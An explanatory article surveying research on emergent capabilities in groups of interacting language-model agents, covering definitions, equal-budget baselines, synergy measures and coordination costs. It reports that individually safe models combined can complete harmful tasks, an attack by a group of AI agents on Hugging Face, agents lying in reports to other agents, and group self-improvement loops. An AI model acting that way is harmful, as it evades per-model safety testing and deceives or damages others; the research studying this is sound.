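# Emergent capabilities in groups of interacting AI agents

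## What it means for a group to have a capability its members lack

A group of AI agents has an emergent capability when the group can do something that none of its members can do alone. Ant and termite colonies have such abilities, and engineers have built groups of simple robots with similar ones. Whether groups of language models have them too matters for AI safety, because developers mostly test their models one at a time and could miss an ability that only a group has.

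An agent here is a language model that works on a task in steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes these steps as a loop in which the model plans, acts through tools such as a web browser or code editor, observes the outcome and plans again. Surrounding software turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text. A chatbot that answers once and stops is not an agent in this sense, because it has no such loop.

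Agents running side by side become a group only when one of them can affect what another does or knows, whether by sending messages or by editing the same files. The members can all be instances of one model, each with its own instructions and its own record of what it has seen. Many experiments on groups use such copies.

Groups also use many tokens, the fragments of text, each about as long as a short word, that language models read and write. The number of tokens that a model or group generates on a task is its token budget. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) expresses a group's budget as the number of independent agents that could run on the same tokens. When four agents in the study debated a decision for two rounds, they used as many tokens as nearly nine agents working alone.

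### The definition and its neighbours

Most of this discussion starts from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a long survey by Hammond, Chan and colleagues that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025. They define emergent behaviours in section 3.6 as those that a complex entity of interacting parts exhibits but that none of the parts exhibits "when viewed individually". In their main example, a single termite may be incapable of building a mound, yet the colony builds one quite proficiently.

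A later survey, *Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), gives a similar definition ("qualitatively new abilities that no single agent can achieve") but also requires that the abilities arise from repeated interaction in a shared environment. That would exclude abilities that come from a single hand-off from one model to another.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent goals. A capability is something the group can do. For goals, they follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that it makes sense to ascribe a goal to something when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Ascribing the goal of building a mound to a termite colony predicts its behaviour very well, even though it may be unreasonable to say that a single termite wants a mound. In this sense, a group may have a goal that it lacks the capability to achieve.

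To test the idea about goals, *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much to pollute. It measured how well the outcome could be predicted by treating each country as a single agent with its own preferences. Under one voting rule, this method cut the prediction error by 95% compared with a baseline that ignored changes in the citizens' preferences. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the method did worse than the baseline. So whether a population behaves like one agent depends a good deal on the rule that combines its members' choices.

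Two other uses of "emergent" are easy to confuse with this one. The first refers to new skills, such as using tools or communicating, that agents sometimes learn by training among other agents. The other agents create the pressure to learn, but the individual agent has the skill. Researchers also call an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones do not, but this use concerns single models of different sizes. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that this second kind of emergence can be an artefact of how a test scores answers.

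### How a group might come to have one

Hammond and colleagues expect dangerous group capabilities to arise when a group overcomes a limitation that had kept its members safe. They sketch three ways this could happen.

In the simplest case, a group overcomes the narrowness of its members. In an example from chemistry, one specialised system plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules and a third handles synthesis. Connected in a cycle of testing and revising, they could design dangerous compounds far beyond the scope of any one of them. This is relevant to an old hope in AI safety that a collection of narrow AI services would be inherently safer than one general agent.

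A group can also plan ahead when the member choosing its actions is short-sighted. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, a common design pairs an "actor" with a "critic". The actor chooses actions based only on the score that the critic gives them. The critic never acts, but learns to predict how much reward will follow. Together they can learn to plan far ahead, because the critic's score reflects distant consequences and the actor receives it immediately.

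Jørgensen and colleagues work through a one-step version. The actor picks an action *a*, the critic supplies a prediction *y* = *q*(*a*), and the world returns the true reward *r*. The actor maximises *y*, the critic minimises the gap between *y* and *r*, and neither maximises *r*. They prove that a simpler model, with one agent that does maximise *r*, is nonetheless a valid higher-level description of the pair. But with a single step there is no long-term planning to explain, so the proof concerns what the pair pursues more than what it can do. An actor and a critic are also two halves of one learning algorithm, which makes them quite different from language models that send each other messages.

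The last and most speculative possibility is that a group improves itself. Hammond and colleagues suggest that as AI takes over more of AI research, a combination of agents could enter a cycle of self-improvement that no single member could sustain. He and colleagues have since built a small system resembling this. Four copies of a small model worked on tasks together, an automatic check screened their output without using human-written answers, and the next generation trained on what passed.

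HiddenBench tests groups on decisions in which each agent holds only some of the decisive facts (split information, from here on). The group's accuracy rose from 51% to 89% over five generations, while groups of agents that had trained only on their own solo work scored far lower. Even after training, an agent answering alone was right less than 18% of the time, so the improvement was in how the agents pooled facts, which is a property of the group.

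By contrast, much of the gain on PlanBench, a set of block-stacking puzzles, came from individual skill. The group's score rose from 61% to 95%, but a single agent's first draft also improved, from 37% to 67%. In the last generation, the group solved no more puzzles than the number that at least one member had already solved. The gains on PlanBench also shrank from about 30 points in the first round to 2 in the fourth. The researchers designed the whole loop, including the rule that a new generation had to beat the old one on fresh problems before replacing it, so these results don't show a group running its own AI research.

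Hammond and colleagues call the discussion "necessarily quite speculative" and note in a footnote that this is the only section of their survey without a case study. They knew of termite-inspired robots that build large structures with no central control, but of no example among advanced agents, such as those built on language models, and none that posed an obvious risk. According to *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's post announcing the survey, most of the dynamics it covers had yet to emerge.

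Eighteen months later, the foundation's research strategist, Will Anderson, wrote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that several of the threats had become real, citing among other examples the 2026 attack by a group of OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face. Reid and colleagues list laboratory findings: populations of language models settle on shared conventions that nobody imposed, and agents prompted to think about what the others might do fall into stable, distinct roles. These are behaviours of the whole group and fit the definition, but it is less clear that they are capabilities. A convention or a division of roles may help a group do something new, but researchers still have to demonstrate that new ability.

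### Emergence or accumulation

Not every capability that a group has and its members lack is emergent in the sense of section 3.6. Hammond and colleagues distinguish emergence from "mere accumulations", in which the whole only adds up what the parts do separately. They cite their Case Study 12 in brackets, apparently as an example of an accumulation. That case study describes a finding from *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) that two models together completed a harmful task 43% of the time, while each alone succeeded less than 3% of the time.

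The rest of the survey does not follow this consistently. Its table of case studies lists Case Study 12 under emergent agency, which also seems inconsistent with the footnote about having no case study. The safety chapter goes further and calls safe models that cause harm in combination the "simplest example" of capabilities that no individual agent possesses.

The pair technically meets the definition, since it does something neither model does individually. It looks like a sum because someone with a complete list of each model's abilities could have predicted the result. But much the same is true of the chemistry example, which Hammond and colleagues count as emergent. If the two cases differ, it is because the chemistry cycle involves feedback. The result of one step changes what the other systems do next, so you can no longer predict where the process will end up from a list of separate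 abilities.

Riedl and Rosas propose a sharper line. They split the information that two agents carry about an outcome into four parts:

total = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either agent, while synergistic information is available only from both together. Suppose two people each hold a coin and the question is whether the coins match. Seeing one coin doesn't help you answer, but seeing both settles it, so all of the information is synergistic. One criterion for emergence requires a group's behaviour to carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task.

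This can be tested, which makes it an improvement on "more than the sum of its parts", but it does not support the aside about accumulation, because plain division of labour passes the test. Suppose a job succeeds only if two agents each do their part, and each independently has a 50% chance of doing so. Knowing how one agent did gives 0.31 bits of information about the outcome, and knowing how both did gives 0.81. With the measure of redundancy that Riedl and Rosas use in their main example, 0.5 of those 0.81 bits are synergistic, and 0.19 are still synergistic if the redundancy is set to zero.

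A group can also pass this test without being competent. In an experiment that Riedl and Rosas describe, ten agents proposed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, and were told only whether the total was too high or too low. Groups given no special instructions showed synergy but little coordination. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself; groups did better when they had both. The full calculation also becomes intractable at six or more variables, so for larger groups researchers must rely on summaries or small subsets of agents.

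The distinction between emergent and accumulated capabilities matters for a theory of groups, because termite mounds and assembly lines should be explained differently. It matters less for safety. A task does the same harm whether the models that completed it interacted closely or only passed work along, and a developer who tests each model alone on the whole task will miss both kinds of capability. The distinction does affect which test to use. An evaluator could in principle predict an accumulated capability by measuring each model on each part of the task, but would have to run the group to find an emergent one.

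### What "no single agent can" leaves open

The phrase at the centre of all these definitions is ambiguous, and different readings give different answers about the same group.

The loosest definition compares a group with one agent on one try. Hammond and colleagues seem to have this comparison in mind when they write that a "one-shot" use of a language model might lack an ability that a population of models has. A group can meet this definition just by making more attempts, without any interaction between its members. If an agent completes a task on a tenth of its tries, there is an 88% chance that at least one of twenty such agents will succeed.

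A stricter comparison gives a single agent, or several working independently, the same token budget as the group. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and found 266, while agents working separately found 21. But the group generated 27 million tokens and the separate agents 6.5 million, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside the code the separate agents had been told to search. Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw when counting only the code both had covered. They found largely different flaws, with only 12 in common, so the group did not just repeat the separate agents' work.

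A group can also be compared with a single agent that has all the information scattered across its members. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on choices such as whom to hire, with the relevant facts split among the members. Groups of its Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. These groups could do what no member could do with its own share of the facts, but they still did worse than one fully informed agent. He et al. report the opposite result on HiddenBench, where four agents that simply forwarded their facts to one another scored 95.9%, against 94.2% for a fully informed agent with the same token budget. However, a gap of under two points on 65 problems is weak evidence.

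There is little sign so far that a group adds much on problems of this kind if one agent can have all the facts. Sometimes one agent can't, because the facts may belong to different organisations or there may be too many of them. He et al. tested the second case with a collection of documents too large for any agent to read in full. Groups that assigned documents to their members answered correctly 86% to 93% of the time, compared with 20% for a group whose members chose their own. Since no single agent can be fully informed on such tasks, the fair comparison is with independent agents on the same token budget.

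## How to tell a group capability from extra computing

Comparing a group with a single agent takes care because the group's members interact and also usually generate several times as much text in total. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that many reported gains from groups come from the extra text. Running the same model several times and taking the most common answer often beats running it once, even though the runs don't interact.

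### The equal-budget ladder

He and colleagues calculate *n*, the number of independent agents that could run on the tokens a group uses. They run the model alone many times (32 times per problem on HiddenBench) to find the average number of tokens per run, then divide the group's tokens by that average. They count only the tokens that agents write, so *n* slightly understates the computing used by a group whose members read a lot of each other's messages.

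The group then faces three tests, in order:

- **Level 1:** it is right more often than one agent.
- **Level 2:** it is right more often than the majority vote of *n* independent agents.
- **Level 3:** it is right more often than pass@n, the chance that at least one of the *n* independent agents is right.

Each lead has to be statistically significant, and a group that fails one test cannot go on to the next.

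Pass@n has a simple formula. Let *p* be the chance that one agent gets a particular question right. All *n* agents get it wrong with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one gets it right with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Averaging over the questions, which is what E stands for, gives

T(*n*) = 1 − E[(1 − *p*)^*n*]

No method of choosing among the *n* answers can score above T(*n*), because it can pick a right answer only if at least one of them is right. This holds for a vote, a comparison of how confident the agents are, or a judge who reads all their reasoning. A group that scores above T(*n*) must have found right answers that independent agents would not have supplied.

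Suppose a test consists of two-option questions. An agent has a 0.9 chance of being right on half of them and a 0.1 chance on the other half, which contain a trap. A group uses as many tokens as three agents working independently.

- One agent scores (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.50.
- A vote of three is right on 97.2% of the easy questions and 2.8% of the trap questions, which again averages 0.50. Voting makes the agents more reliable on the questions they already understand and more reliably wrong on the others.
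- At least one of three is right on 99.9% of the easy questions and 27.1% of the trap questions, so pass@3 is 0.635.

A group that scores 0.60 on this test beats both a single agent and the vote, but a good judge choosing among three separate answers could do as well. Only a score above 0.635 is higher than such a judge could reach.

The formula has to use each question's own *p*. Using the average *p* of 0.5 instead gives 0.875, which is far too high. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so a second and third try help less than they would if every question had a *p* of 0.5.

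Which level matters most depends on whether anyone can check the answers. If a computer can verify a proof, or an attacker can try out an exploit, independent agents achieve pass@n, because the check picks out whichever attempt worked. For this reason, He and colleagues treat the vote and pass@n as the same on their computer-checked algebra proofs. A decision such as whom to hire has no such check. Pass@n is then a ceiling that practical ways of choosing may never reach, and a group that falls between the vote and pass@n could still be the best option available.

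### Four groups on the ladder

HiddenBench shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Each problem has three options. The facts every member knows favour a wrong option, and only the members' private facts, taken together, point to the right one. A study by He and colleagues tested groups of four copies of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, on these problems and varied how the members communicated. On a blackboard, members post and read messages on a common board. In a debate, they exchange answers and reasons. Shared context puts every member's facts into a common record along with free-form comments, while fact forwarding only lets members pass on their own facts word for word.

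| How members communicate | *n* | Group accuracy | Pass@n | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackboard | 8.6 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Two-round debate | 8.8 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Shared context | 7.9 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 3 |
| Fact forwarding | 6.2 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 3 |

The blackboard group beats the majority vote despite being wrong on most problems. Level 2 is an easy test here because agents with only part of the facts mostly choose the wrong option, which makes their majority vote wrong too. Pass@n is much more demanding, partly because there are only three options, so nine agents guessing at random would include the right answer 97% of the time. The debate's failure to reach level 3 therefore doesn't show that its members learned nothing from each other. The success of shared context and fact forwarding, however, is hard to explain by selection.

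A group can also do better against its pass@n baseline by writing less. Fact forwarding's accuracy minus its pass@n is 0.325 higher than the same difference for the two-round debate. Higher accuracy accounts for 0.271 of this gap. The other 0.054 arises because fact forwarding uses fewer tokens, so it is compared with fewer independent agents, which lowers its pass@n.

### What the independent agents lacked

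The ladder equalizes computing but not information. In the HiddenBench comparison, each independent agent saw only what one group member had seen at the start. The fully informed agent described earlier, which had the same token budget, scored within two points of fact forwarding.

Fact forwarding beat pass@n by 0.310, but giving all the facts to one agent would have achieved 0.293 of that 0.310. So nearly all of the gain came from restoring missing information.

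Another gap in the ladder is that its baseline consists of agents that each make a separate attempt, when the same budget could also let one agent work for longer. If a problem takes fifty steps and each agent stops after ten, a vote among them won't complete the remaining steps. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) identified cases, in problems about whether points in a network are connected, where one long chain of reasoning has an exponential advantage over many short ones run in parallel.

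*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar result for tasks in which a model must carry out a long series of steps correctly. At each turn, Google's Gemma 3 model either reasoned before answering or gave many quick answers that were put to a vote. Both methods used the same number of tokens on average. Voting helped only slightly, and much less than reasoning did.

Longer runs do not always do better, though. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared two methods on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. One made separate attempts and took a vote, and the other made attempts in sequence, each building on the previous ones. Separate attempts did better for all three models tested, plausibly because a competition problem fits within a single attempt, so fresh tries help more than extra length.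 Nobody can tell in advance which baseline will be stronger on a new task, so a convincing claim about a group should show that the group beats both. He and colleagues include an agent that answers four times in sequence among their reference methods, but the three levels do not depend on it.

Tran and Kiela directly compared groups with one longer run by a single agent. They gave the single agent and five kinds of group, including debates and teams with assigned roles, the same cap on reasoning tokens and tested them on questions that require chaining several facts together. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% across four models and two sets of questions, while the best kind of group averaged 38.8%. With a cap of 10,000, the difference was much smaller, at 42.6% against 42.3%. Groups did better than the single agent with a cap of 100 tokens, but that left hardly any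 room for reasoning.

The caps were equal, but actual use differed, mostly to the single agent's disadvantage. In one comparison with a cap of 1,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 220 to 290 tokens of reasoning when working alone and roughly twice as many when working in a chain of agents. The single agent still got more questions right.

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect this. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything that a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that agents in a group pass on. Because the agents compute *M* from *C*, the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than *C* does:

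I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another. The inequality is true, but it describes what a perfect reasoner could extract from *C*, and language models are not perfect reasoners. Tran and Kiela acknowledge this limit and tested its effect by replacing some of the input with random tokens. The single agent remained ahead with 30% replaced, but the chain of agents was clearly better with 70% replaced. The argument also requires that one agent can see everything in *C*, so it does not apply to a group whose members hold different private facts.

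### Measuring synergy instead

Another approach is to look for signs of interdependence in the agents' behavior, without comparing scores. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) introduces two measures of this interdependence for the number-guessing game described earlier, in which ten agents have to hit a hidden total.

The first takes two agents at a time and asks how well their current guesses predict their next ones. The synergistic part of that prediction is the pair's score, and the median over all pairs is the group's. The second measure looks at the whole group:

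*S* = I(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ I(*X*ₖ now; *V* next)

*V* is how far the group's total is from the target, and *X*ₖ is the guess of agent *k*. A positive *S* means that the group's error predicts its own next value better than the summed contributions of the individual guesses do. If several agents carry the same information, the sum counts it several times, so *S* can be negative even in a group that has synergy. For both measures, Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled versions of the data to rule out chance patterns.

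The experiment used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI. The agents could not send messages or see each other's guesses, and did not know how many others were playing. Riedl ran 200 groups with basic instructions, 200 whose agents each had an invented personality, and 200 whose agents had personalities and were also told to consider what the others might do. About 32% of groups showed significant synergy on the pairwise measure. Only 3.5% did on the whole-group measure, which is less than the 5% expected by chance at that threshold, but the evidence on this measure is strong when the groups are pooled.

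More synergy did not lead to more success. Success rates did not differ significantly among the three conditions, although pairwise synergy was significant in 37% of groups with basic instructions and only 18% of groups whose agents were told to think about the others. The latter groups nevertheless coordinated best, in the sense that their agents' guesses, taken together, best predicted where the group was heading.

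Synergy does not have to go with success. It concerns how well agents' behaviour predicts what comes next, and the behaviour of two agents together can predict the group's next mistake or its next success. Groups that fail also keep playing for longer, which gives them more time to develop patterns, so synergy can even appear to go with failure. Riedl therefore used only the first ten rounds for the result mentioned earlier, that synergy helped only alongside redundancy.

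Riedl also makes clear that the experiment was never meant to show that a group can outdo one agent. Each of the ten players guesses a number from 0 to 50, so the total lies between 0 and 500. A single player who could guess the total directly would find it within nine guesses by halving the range each time. The game is hard only because ten players have to divide the total among themselves. Synergy can show that agents depend on each other, which helps explain how a group works, but a claim about capability still needs a baseline.

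### Scoring members and groups separately

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) proposes separate scores for individual and collective capability. It uses games in the mathematical sense, where every combination of actions has a known payoff for each agent. An agent's individual capability is the share of the available payoff that it obtains, given what the others do. If its worst possible response would earn 0 and its best 10, an agent that earns 8 has a capability of 0.8.

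Collective capability, written δ, measures how far agents get beyond what their individual skill guarantees. For agents with perfect individual capability, it satisfies

average payoff = *w*₀ + δ (*w*\* − *w*₀)

where *w*₀ is the worst average payoff at which no agent could gain by changing its own action, and *w*\* is the best average payoff possible. Their example has two self-driving cars choosing between a motorway worth 6 and a coastal road worth 2. If both take the same route, congestion costs each of them 3 on the motorway or 2 on the coast. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so two individually perfect cars both take it and earn 3 each. If they split up, they earn 6 and 2, an average of 4. Here δ is 0 for cars that both take the motorway and 1 for cars that manage to split up.

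You could not tell which of these would happen by testing either car alone. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this holds generally. For any values of the other measures and any value of collective capability from 0 to 1, there is a game with those values. So you can't work out how agents would do together by watching them only alone, or vice versa.

Putting numbers on this is harder. Even with observations of both kinds, their method gives only upper limits on the two capabilities. In simulations on randomly generated games, it estimated capability much less accurately than it estimated how similar the agents' preferences were. Hammond later led the 2025 survey of multi-agent risks, which describes measures of this kind as requiring a lot of computation and being of unproven practical use. The survey adds that they may require information about deployed agents that outsiders, and even other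 developers, do not have.

Real tasks also rarely come with a table of payoffs. Nobody can list every action open to a group of agents writing software, let alone put a value on each combination. The ladder needs only final answers and token counts, though someone must still be able to tell which answers are right.

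## When working together helps and when it hurts

A message can help the agent that reads it by supplying a missing fact or by prompting it to think more about facts it already has. Only the first benefit needs a group, because independent agents can also use their tokens to think more.

Talking helped very little on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that every group member sees in full. He and colleagues found that groups of four answered 90.9% correctly with a shared message board and 89.9% after two rounds of debate. Neither result was significantly better than a single agent's, although each group used about four times as many tokens. With the same number of tokens, pass@n, the share of questions that at least one of n independent attempts answers correctly, was about 95%.

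Debate can even make agents abandon correct answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed an experiment by Choi, Zhu and Li in which five agents answered separately and then debated. Averaged over 14 pairings of models and benchmarks, one agent scored 67.0% and a vote on the five initial answers scored 74.7%. After the debate, the score was 71.5%, so on average the group would have done better to vote without debating.

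A simple model shows how this can happen. Let *p* be the share of agents that are right before a round of discussion, *a* the chance that a wrong agent switches to the right answer, and *b* the chance that a right agent switches to a wrong one. Then

change in *p* = (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

which is negative whenever *p* is above *a* / (*a* + *b*). If discussion corrects 30% of wrong agents and misleads 10% of right ones, the turning point is 75%. Agents that start at 50% rise to 60%, but agents that start at 90% fall to 84%. The model assumes that *a* and *b* don't depend on how many others are right, which is unrealistic, but it explains why discussion that corrects more often than it misleads can still do harm.

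### Pooling scattered facts

Groups have more to gain when each member knows something different, but they often fail to use that knowledge. In Anthropic's test, which scattered facts among the members and had two options, groups of every model except Mythos 5 scored 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The facts that everyone knew pointed to the wrong option, and discussion did not correct for this.

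This happens partly because any of the four members can bring up a shared fact, but only one can bring up a private fact. If each member mentions 40% of what it knows, a shared fact has an 87% chance of coming up and a private one only 40%. Repetition then makes the shared facts look stronger than they are. When three colleagues favour the same job candidate, their opinions seem like three pieces of evidence, even if all three rely on the same line of the CV.

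Anthropic describes the same pattern, in which members either never share their private facts or stop pressing them once the group reaches a consensus. Psychologists have long known this pattern from human groups. He and colleagues add that agents in a debate tend to pass on conclusions drawn from partial facts, and that the agents that receive them adopt these conclusions in place of the facts they lack. This helps explain why groups that forwarded only facts did so well on HiddenBench.

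Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, studied where conversations between agents break down. They gave each of two copies of a model half of a problem and compared the pair with a single agent that had both halves. The 32 tasks were easy for an agent with all the information. Across 11 models, pairs generally did worse than the single agent, and the weakest models lost about half of their solo score.

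Failed conversations had four common faults. Agents stated things that neither half of the problem supported, did not ask their partner for missing facts, did not combine the two halves before answering, and accepted a proposed answer without rechecking it. Failing to combine the halves was the best single predictor of how much a pair lost. When Sun and colleagues added an instruction against each fault to the prompt, the pairs recovered a substantial part of the loss, so the models were able to avoid much of this but often didn't.

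Telling agents to trust each other more would be a risky fix. An agent that gives more weight to a lone dissenter will pool private facts better, but it will also be easier to deceive. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent made decisions based on reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

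### Dividing the reading and the search

Members can also gather different facts by dividing up the work. On DocSweep, the large document collection described earlier, the best group scored 93%, while self-organized groups scored 20%. In the best group, three members read separate parts of the collection and a fourth combined their findings.

The self-organized groups could plan before reading and claim documents on a shared board, but their members kept opening the same documents. Groups did much better when the model wrote instructions for them in advance. All three kinds of group used as many tokens as four to five independent agents, so the difference came from how they divided the reading.

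But the single agent failed because of a limit on how many actions each agent could take. He and colleagues included a question only if a reader who opened every relevant document could answer it and a single agent limited to 12 actions mostly could not. One agent with a higher limit should therefore be able to answer many of these questions. They also selected the questions using the same model they tested, so the scores may not carry over to other models.

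Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities did not inherently require a group. The 45 coordinating agents reviewed each other's findings, built their own tools and came to specialize in different kinds of flaw. At first sight they also seemed far more efficient, finding 266 flaws at about 100,000 tokens each, while the separate agents found 21 at about 310,000 tokens each.

Most of this gap comes from where the agents looked, since about half of the group's flaws lay outside the core code that the separate agents had to search. If we count only the group's flaws in the core but still include all the tokens it used, its tokens per flaw double to about 200,000. The remaining difference could be partly luck, because each method had only one run and one side found only 21 flaws. The group's main advantage may have been the freedom to search where flaws were easy to find. The separate agents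 lacked that freedom, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the forum added.

The overlap could have been at most 21 flaws, the number the separate agents found, so 12 is a larger overlap than a comparison with 266 suggests. The group missed the other nine. The separate agents found about 12 of the roughly 130 flaws that the group found in the core. Biologists use overlaps like this to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If every flaw were equally easy to find, the same calculation would put the total in the core at about 230. Neither search was close to finding every flaw, and running both was worthwhile.

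The choice of model also mattered. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found the 266 flaws, while a coordinated group running Opus 4.8 found 41.

### Groups that organize and train themselves

The self-organized groups did poorly on DocSweep, but He and colleagues had more success with self-organization on HiddenBench. They allowed each of four identical agents to read only one message, but let agents give this allowance to one another. In about a third of runs, one agent collected enough allowances to read everything and became a hub without being assigned that role. Accuracy was 68%, compared with 50% for groups that could not transfer allowances.

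These groups used about as many tokens as 21 independent agents. The transfers added little to this total, since groups without them used about as many as 20. Groups with a hub that the researchers had appointed in advance reached 86% with only as many tokens as 11 independent agents. Self-organizing agents spent about two thirds of their tokens on coordination, such as negotiating over who should read or waiting for the hub to finish.

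Only one of six models, Qwen3.8-27B, formed hubs regularly. The much larger gpt-oss-120b did so in under 5% of runs, and the other four never did. The ability to transfer allowances raised these five models' accuracy by less than four points. It is therefore hard to conclude that groups of capable agents generally develop hubs.

Results from groups that train on their own output are similarly hard to interpret. On PlanBench, training improved single agents as well as the group. At the start of training, at least one member ended with a valid plan on 68% of problems, but the group submitted a valid plan on only 61%. By the end, both figures were 95%. About 27 points of the group's 34-point gain therefore came from members producing better plans, and 7 came from the group choosing better among them.

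The members revised their plans after reading each other's drafts, so some of those 27 points may also come from working together. Others may come from shorter responses, because the share of calls that hit the length limit fell from 60% to 27%. He and colleagues did not train single agents on plans those agents wrote alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required a group.

The way training rewards members can also make a group worse. He et al. trained small models to find contradictions planted in software documentation and combined the members' findings into one list. Before training, 33% of the contradictions reported by groups of four were real. Rewarding each agent for its own list cut this to 12%, because an agent could raise its own score with doubtful claims while the errors accumulated in the joint list. Giving every member the group's score did little better, at 15%.

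The best method was Shapley credit, which rewards each member for its average contribution over all the orders in which the group could have formed. It splits the reward for a finding among the agents that reported it and penalizes the agents that made wrong claims. With this method, 58% of the reported contradictions were real.

### What coordination costs

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured gains and losses across many kinds of work. The revised version covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and one of five ways of organizing the work: a single agent, independent agents, a manager with workers, agents that debate as equals, or a hybrid of the previous two.

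| Benchmark | Single agent | Best group | Change, best group | Change, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 0.318 | 0.347 | +9% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 0.344 | 0.350 | +2% | −19% |
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 0.349 | 0.631 | +81% | +57% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 0.522 | 0.511 | −2% | −15% |
| Sequential planning (PlanCraft) | 0.568 | 0.346 | −39% | −70% |
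| Office tasks (Workbench) | 0.629 | 0.664 | +6% | −11% |

The financial questions divide easily because one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In PlanCraft, agents craft objects in the game Minecraft, and each step depends on the one before. A single agent does this in a few steps by looking up the recipe, moving the ingredients and crafting the object. Managed groups assigned the recipe, the inventory check and the crafting to different agents, and the job became a long exchange of messages.

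Kim and colleagues measure this overhead in turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. On average, a single agent took 7.2 turns, independent agents took 11.4 in total, and hybrid groups took 44.3, about six times as many as the single agent. On a fixed budget, a hybrid group therefore has about a sixth as much reasoning for each turn.

The study matched groups and single agents on reasoning tokens, but it also reports that hybrid groups had only a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens as single agents, at nearly the same success rate. Hybrid groups therefore seem to have used more tokens in total, and some of the gain on financial analysis may come from the extra computing.

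Errors can also spread from one agent to the final answer. Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold and managed groups only 4.4-fold, because a manager can catch a mistake before combining the results. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. Independent groups failed on 63% of tasks, 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed on 53%. A program joined the independent agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so these groups are a much weaker baseline than the majority vote on the ladder.

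The study's best-known claim is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Less improvement is possible at that point, while the overhead of coordination stays the same. In the table, the best group outperforms the single agent on all three benchmarks below 45% and does worse on two of the three above it. The rule also held for 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark on software repair and command-line tasks.

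Even so, 45% is a rough figure. It comes from dividing one fitted coefficient by another, and the numerator, the direct effect of the number of agents, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The term for falling returns is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark. With only six benchmarks, it is hard to separate the effect of single-agent performance from the effect of task type.

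The full statistical model has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in success on configurations it was not fitted to. A simpler version with only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) had reported 0.513 for an earlier version with four benchmarks. The statistical model is more useful for ranking ways of organizing the work. It picked the best one in 87% of held-out cases, though these came from benchmarks already included in the data used to fit it.

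Larger groups need more coordination. In Kim and colleagues' data, doubling the number of agents roughly triples the number of turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that groups building applications used the fewest tokens per agent at around eight agents. In larger groups, use per agent rose and total use kept rising.

Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. Unlike the agents searching for vulnerabilities, these agents depended on each other's code. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but few made it into the shared version, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by each keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files and got most of their changes accepted. All the games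 were bad, whichever model built them and whether or not the prompt assigned roles or a chief executive.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices, so a group of them explores far fewer ideas than you would expect from its size. When 30 agents started work on the game together, 18 picked the same name for their branch of the code. In another test, Anthropic asked agents to each create something impressive, and more than half built one of two kinds of program. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

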